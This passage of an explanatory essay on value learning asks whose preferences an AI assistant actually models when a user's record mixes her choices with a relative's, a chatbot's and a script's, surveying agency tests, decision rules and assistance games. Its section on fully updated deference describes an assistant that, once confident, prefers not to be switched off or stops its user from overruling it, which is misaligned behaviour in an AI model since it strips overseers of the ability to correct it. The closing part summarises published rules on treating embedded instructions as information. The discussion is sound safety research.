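where $V$ is the lowest acceptable score, $q$ is slightly above the average score from pursuing an unrelated goal, and $p$ is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If $V = 0.5$, $q = 0.01$ and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues think that realistic figures would be prohibitive, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes.

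The proof assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing how Ana feels about scorpions doesn't help predict how she feels about snakes. Another theorem lets similar outcomes share a reward. As de Font-Reaulx argued, human values are much more connected than the proof assumes, so the true requirement is probably lower. The idea still helps to rank wrong referents, because another human's preferences contain a lot of information about Ana's, while a script's behaviour contains very little.

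Putting these considerations together gives a tentative order for a system with a lot of power, from the smallest expected loss to the largest:

1. Ana in another mood, or someone who resembles her and cares about her. The weights differ a little and nothing important is missing.
2. A group that includes Ana. If her brother gives her medicine no weight and the system averages the two of them, it spends 75 on food and 25 on medicine. That is as bad for her as a budget of 87, whereas modelling him alone would leave her with no medicine.
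3. A stranger. Ana benefits from the stranger's general goodwill and from any wishes about the world they both live in, and loses wherever the stranger is selfish.
4. A script, a measuring channel or some other entity with goals unrelated to hers.
5. An entity that wants the opposite of what she wants.

An AI stand-in could rank almost anywhere from first to fourth. Its everyday answers resemble a person's, which suggests ranking it near the stranger, but nobody knows where its extrapolated preferences would lead. Hostile simulators probably rank fourth, since they would want Ana's resources for their own purposes but wouldn't necessarily want to harm her.

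The order can change with the system's power and with how it interprets the entity. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently restrained system can do some good with an objective that contains very little information, and an assistant that can only book trips and spend small sums can't do much damage, whoever it is acting for. The script is also far less dangerous if the system correctly recognises that the script has no wishes.

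The worst outcome on the list can occur even when the system models the right person. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational reading of Ana, which assumes she always chooses what she least wants, a system could predict all her choices and still pursue the opposite of what she wants.

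## Checking the referent and limiting the damage

A system that has modelled the wrong entity may still predict the record perfectly, so good predictions don't show whom it serves. Before the company lets Ana's assistant do more than book trips and spend small sums, it needs evidence from outside the model, and the easiest place to look is the history of the data.

### Following the record back to Ana

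Logs may show which device sent a message, whether someone typed or pasted it, and whether the chatbot drafted it. With those labels, the 66% acceptance rate for Friday calls splits into 90% for drafts Ana sent without reading and 30% for replies she wrote herself. The assistant would then stop inferring that she likes to work on Friday evenings. The logs could also show that a mail program, not Ana, opens the newsletters.

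A log identifies who produced the words, but somebody else may have made the decision. If Ana told the chatbot to decline politely, the refusal is hers even though she typed none of it. If her brother uses her laptop while she is logged in, his choices are recorded as hers. Older records may have no author labels.

The company can also watch Ana choose. It might put 20 new invitations to her in person, where neither her brother nor the chatbot can answer, and compare her answers with the assistant's predictions. Say she accepts six. A model that gives her a 30% chance of accepting each invitation makes this result much more probable than a model that says 66%:

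$$\left(\frac{0.30}{0.66}\right)^{6}\left(\frac{0.70}{0.34}\right)^{14} \approx 217.$$

Twenty questions are therefore enough to show that the mixed record is unreliable on this point, provided the candidates would answer them differently. Ana, her brother and the chatbot would all cancel a duplicate booking, so even a thousand duplicate bookings wouldn't help the company tell the three apart. The company also needs a baseline, because a model can score well just by giving the answers most people would give. The digital twins were hardly more accurate than a language model with no information about the person.

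Fresh choices test only the predicted policy, and only in the situations the company asked about. They can't test the extrapolation, because there is no Ana with years of extra reflection to compare it with. They also don't establish what she wants, since the anti-rational reading of Ana predicts all 20 answers just as well as the sensible reading does.

If the company is still unsure who the referent is, it can test whether this matters for a particular decision. It reruns the whole chain with similar alternatives in Ana's place, such as exhausted Ana, Ana without her notes, and her brother, and compares the recommended actions. If every version recommends cancelling the duplicate booking, the assistant can cancel it without knowing whom it has modelled. If the recommendations differ on Friday calls, the company can use the loss formula to estimate Ana's loss from each mistake. A change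 in the recommended action isn't alarming if the options are nearly tied.

Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same extrapolation procedure and so share its mistakes. Alternatives close to Ana also resemble her in the ways that keep losses small, so the company should include a very different one, such as the mail script. Versions that agree about travel bookings may still disagree about options that only a more powerful system could find.

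### Agent or device?

With a candidate as remote as the script, the company also needs to know whether the entity has any goals. Several research groups have built formal tests for this. Most draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set two kinds of explanation against each other. A *device* explanation is a list of reactions, which gives a response to each situation. An *agent* explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best step towards it. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many device explanations, and $M_g$ the same average over agent explanations. If the two kinds start with even odds, then

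$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The averaging prevents device explanations from being favoured automatically. Some list of reactions fits almost any behaviour, but there are so many possible lists that each gets a tiny share of the probability. A few simple goals can each get a large share, so a goal that fits the behaviour gains a lot of support.

The researchers tried this on a triangle that moved around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. Modelled as a device, the triangle could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which still allowed about $10^{14}$ different lists of fixed reactions. Modelled as an agent, it could want any of the four balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of explanation assigned to the movements, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

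| Movement | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Changes target midway, test allows one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 | device |
| Changes target midway, test allows several | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

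For the direct route, the difference is 6.85 before rounding, so the agent explanation makes the movements about 940 times as probable ($e^{6.85}$). The 66-step route shows that a clumsy agent can still pass the test. The triangle that changed its target is the most relevant case for a shared account, because once the test allows changes of goal, Ana and her brother taking turns could look like one agent who changes their mind.

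Some systems are hard to classify. A thermostat is about as easy to describe by its rule ("if it's too cold, start heating") as by its goal, and Ana's automatic reply seems similar. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is purely reactive. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, so it is easier to describe as an agent that wants to win. By the same reasoning, Ana's chatbot might easily pass as an agent that wants people to like its drafts.

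Behaviour can also look purposeful by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any agent could, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently, and describes experiments that would detect this.

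In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). The experimenters then move the cheese to the left with probability 0.9 and let the mouse learn about the change. Going right now succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.

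The company could run a similar experiment on Ana's account by changing the mail system so that each automatic reply also deletes the message it answers. The script would keep replying, but Ana would switch it off as soon as she found out about the deletions.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether the tester includes the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. The thermostat and its designers together therefore count as an agent. Similarly, the script counts as an agent only together with Ana, who set it up, so a tester can trace a device back to the person whose purpose it serves. If the company traced the chatbot this way, it would arrive at the chatbot's makers.

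If a human and a robot share a utility function, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This is a weakness for value learning because an assistant that had learned Ana's preferences well would be hard to distinguish from Ana, and the assistant made some of the bookings in her record.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. They take a possible goal and consider policies that pursue it with varying skill but are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actions than pure chance does. For a mouse that chooses between two directions and heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the score is

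$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19.$$

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

By this measure, Ana's script is more goal-directed than Ana. If the goal is to answer messages when she is away and stay silent when she isn't, the script scores 0.69 per message. Ana, who takes the morning train nine times in ten, scores 0.37 per trip. A policy that always avoids a goal scores as high as one that always achieves it, so the measure can't rule out the anti-rational reading of Ana.

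MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which outcomes the tester considers. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions, so they don't think scoring a language model against the text it writes would be very useful. If the tester overlooks the real goal, the score may be much too low. The tester also has to run different policies in the system's environment, so Ana's record alone wouldn't be enough.

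### Why passing doesn't make something a person

Later critics doubt that these tests measure a property of the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices about where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. If any goal counts as meaningful, for example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

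Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, likewise conclude that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Ana may take the morning train because she likes it or because she wants to arrive before her manager. The mathematics also gets much harder when two agents respond to each other, as Ana and her assistant do, because each must predict what the other expects.

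Researchers have looked for better evidence of agency and goals than behaviour alone. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) calls it circular to infer agency only from behaviour, and recommends starting from the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate goals from ability by measuring whether models use the abilities they have. Most of the models it tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with attempts to read goal-related information from a model's internal activity. The agent it tested coped with changes to its surroundings that didn't make the task harder, but goal-like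 cues unrelated to the task affected its behaviour.

Even a perfect test of agency wouldn't identify a person. Kenton and colleagues count a firm as an agent if it would change its prices when its customers became more sensitive to price. A hospital board might also pass, as might a chatbot that changes its drafts when told that circumstances have changed. A person can also fail. The randomly moving triangle was rated 92% likely to be a device, and Ana might be rated a device too if the company tested her on how she dismisses cookie notices. An entity that fails in every setting the company tries is probably a poor candidate for having wishes. If an entity passes, the company still has to find out whether it is Ana. The tests also don't address the moral question of whether its wishes should count.

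### Choosing while the referent is in doubt

Suppose the checks leave the company with a probability of 0.6 that the assistant should serve Ana, 0.3 that it should serve the household and 0.1 that it should serve the chatbot. The assistant has two plans:

| | Ana (0.6) | Household (0.3) | Chatbot (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | −10 | −10 | +200 | 11 |
| Cautious plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

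The bold plan wins by 11 to 1 (0.6 × −10 + 0.3 × −10 + 0.1 × 200 = 11) because the chatbot's score is so large, even though there is a 90% chance that the plan would harm whomever the assistant should serve. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so multiplying both of the chatbot's scores by ten would describe the same preferences. With the scores in the table, the bold plan wins whenever the chatbot's probability is above about 5%, but after the multiplication 0.55% is enough. The usual choice formula can easily assign inflated scores like these to software.

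One remedy is to rescale each candidate's utilities so that its worst available option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Ana and the household then give the cautious plan 1 and the bold plan 0, and the chatbot does the opposite. The expected scores become 0.9 for the cautious plan and 0.1 for the bold one, which reverses the decision.

But the rescaled scores depend on which other plans are on the list. Suppose a third plan would delete the entire account. Ana and the household rate it −1,000, and the chatbot rates it 0. No candidate would pick this plan, but it stretches the scale for Ana and the household so much that their rescaled score for the bold plan rises to 0.989 (990/1,001), almost as high as their score of 1 for the cautious plan. The expected scores are then 0.99 for the bold plan and 0.90 for the cautious one, so the bold plan wins again.

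The company could avoid this by fixing the top and bottom of the scale in advance, or by letting the candidates vote, with each vote weighted by that candidate's probability. A vote favours the cautious plan by 0.9 to 0.1 and limits the chatbot's influence, but it would also limit the influence of a candidate with a good reason for an extreme score. If the third candidate were Ana's sick mother, and only the bold plan included her medicine, the company might want the +200 to count in full. Choosing a scale means deciding how much each candidate's interests matter, which can't be worked out from the probabilities.

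The company should also check what the 0.1 refers to. If the company always meant the assistant to serve Ana, 0.1 can only be the chance that the chatbot produced the evidence. If the chatbot did produce it, the assistant has learned little about Ana and should fall back on what it knows about people in general. If that knowledge suggests that Ana would also rate the bold plan −10, the +200 drops out of the calculation and the plan's expected utility is −10. The chatbot's score should be included only if there is a real chance that the company should be serving the chatbot.

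### Depending less on one pointer

The assistant could act only when every candidate prefers the action to doing nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0 to all of them, the cautious plan passes and the bold plan fails. This rule doesn't require a common scale, since it only checks whether each score is above zero. But every candidate gets a veto, even one with a 1% probability, and doing nothing can harm Ana if she needs medicine. The rule also offers no protection if all the candidates are wrong.

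Asking Ana brings in new evidence. The question should reach her directly, for example by phone, because the chatbot might answer an email. It should not include a summary of her supposed past choices, since people sometimes defend altered answers as their own. Ana can give only her present view. The assistant might still gain by asking when she is tired or by asking somebody else, so the company should decide in advance whom the assistant asks and when.

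Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, proposes a larger change in *Policy Alignment*, which he first called "policy approval". A value learner takes Ana's utilities but uses its own beliefs about what will happen. Demski would have the assistant choose what Ana would want it to do, judged by her beliefs as well as her utilities. If $e$ is the assistant's evidence, it looks for the action $b$ with the highest value of

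$$\sum_o P_{\text{Ana}}(o \mid \text{the assistant does } b \text{ after seeing } e)\,U_{\text{Ana}}(o).$$

One reason is that we can't fully separate people's beliefs from their utilities by observing their choices. Suppose Ana won't pay more than 1 to avoid a hotel fire. She may think a fire would cost her 1,000 and has a probability of 0.001, or that it would cost her 10 and has a probability of 0.1, and she would make the same choice either way. Demski draws on a general mathematical result by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker that different combinations of probabilities and utilities can lead to all the same decisions. An assistant that learns the combination doesn't have to separate the probabilities from the utilities.

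The two approaches can lead to different actions even if the assistant knows Ana's utilities exactly. Suppose a plan is worth +10 to her if it succeeds and −10 if it fails. The assistant thinks the chance of success is 90%, which gives the plan an expected value of +8. Ana thinks the chance is 10%, which gives it an expected value of −8, and there is no time to discuss it. A value learner goes ahead, but a policy-aligned assistant doesn't, because it knows that Ana wouldn't want it to.

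A commenter objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner, unaware of this, would disapprove. Demski replied that an owner who thought the AI was reliable about lotteries would approve of a general policy of buying tickets, and an owner who didn't would have good reason to want it to hold back. He responded similarly to the worry that human beliefs are poor, saying that people can learn and can decide to trust an algorithm more than themselves. He conceded that human beliefs are probably inconsistent, so the assistant would still have to separate Ana's real beliefs from her mistakes, and that some of its policies might be too complicated for her to understand.

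Policy approval protects Ana somewhat against an assistant that is overconfident about the world, but much less against one that is wrong about who she is. If the assistant thinks her brother is the user, it will look for policies he would approve of, given his beliefs as well as his wishes.

### When the system thinks it has learned enough

A system that is uncertain about what people want can have a reason to let them stop it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues have developed this idea in *assistance games*, where a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows.

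For example, a hotel booking is worth 6 to Ana if she will like the hotel and −4 if she won't, and the assistant thinks these are equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 1 on average (0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4), and doing nothing is worth 0. Proposing the booking and letting her refuse is worth 3 on average, because she accepts only when she will like the hotel. The assistant therefore does best by leaving the decision to her.

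As the assistant learns, the advantage of asking shrinks. Once it is 99% sure she will like the hotel, booking without asking is worth 5.90 and asking is worth 5.94. If the time she spends answering is worth even 0.1, the assistant should book without asking. And if it expects her to mistakenly refuse 5% of good hotels, asking is worth only about 5.64, so it has a reason to prevent her from refusing.

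Alignment researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Uncertainty makes the assistant defer to Ana only because she can teach it something. Once it believes it has learned all it can from her, it has no further reason to let her overrule it. If it foresees reaching that point, it may already prefer not to be switched off, so it can finish learning and then act on what it has learned.

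Keeping the assistant permanently uncertain doesn't solve this. If nothing Ana does could teach it about its goal, it has no reason to consult her and will act on a fixed average of the possibilities. With the probabilities and scores in the earlier example, it would choose the bold plan.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response from Yudkowsky's organisation to Russell's. In its parody, humans celebrate having programmed an AI to optimise their preferences rather than its own, and the AI announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is still uncertain which colour that is, but finding out won't help anyone.

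Defenders of assistance games can reply that the system only has to defer while it is ignorant. If its learning method leads to the right answer, people lose little when it stops deferring, and its uncertainty protects them until then. Critics think nobody knows how to specify such a method, and they want a safeguard that still works if the designers get it wrong. The two sides can agree on the mathematics and still disagree about how likely designers are to succeed.

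If the assistant has the wrong referent, learning more may make things worse. Say it becomes 99% sure that the user is whoever writes most of the messages, which is the chatbot. When Ana tries to switch it off, it will treat her as an outsider interfering with its user, and every new draft will make it more confident. Her right to stop it therefore can't depend on its conclusions about who the user is. Designers would have to build in that right separately, and nobody has shown how to do this reliably for a system much more capable than its users.

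### Whom today's assistants are told to serve

Chatbot companies specify in writing whom a model should serve, but the model may not always behave as intended.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude names three kinds of *principals*, whose instructions Claude should take into account: Anthropic, the *operators* who build products on Claude, and the *users* who interact with it. Claude should generally trust them in that order. Their status depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are, so another AI agent can be an operator or a user.

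Claude should treat instructions from anyone else as information. If Ana shares an email that contains an instruction, Claude should take its presence into account but shouldn't obey it just because it's there. The same applies to instructions in search results and from AI agents that aren't principals. When Claude directs other agents, it acts as their operator or user, and whatever they send back is information. If an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved the action, and should check it against other evidence if the consequences could be serious.

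The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. Root-level rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come system-level instructions from OpenAI, then developers' instructions, then users'. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, although someone with authority can tell the model to follow them. A message from another AI agent that arrives as a tool output is therefore only information, unless a developer or user has said otherwise.

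Under either set of rules, an assistant that reads one of the chatbot's drafts as a document shouldn't follow instructions in it. But a message in the user's turn normally carries the user's authority, whether Ana, her brother or the chatbot wrote it. If the company wants only Ana to have that authority, it has to control who can write there.
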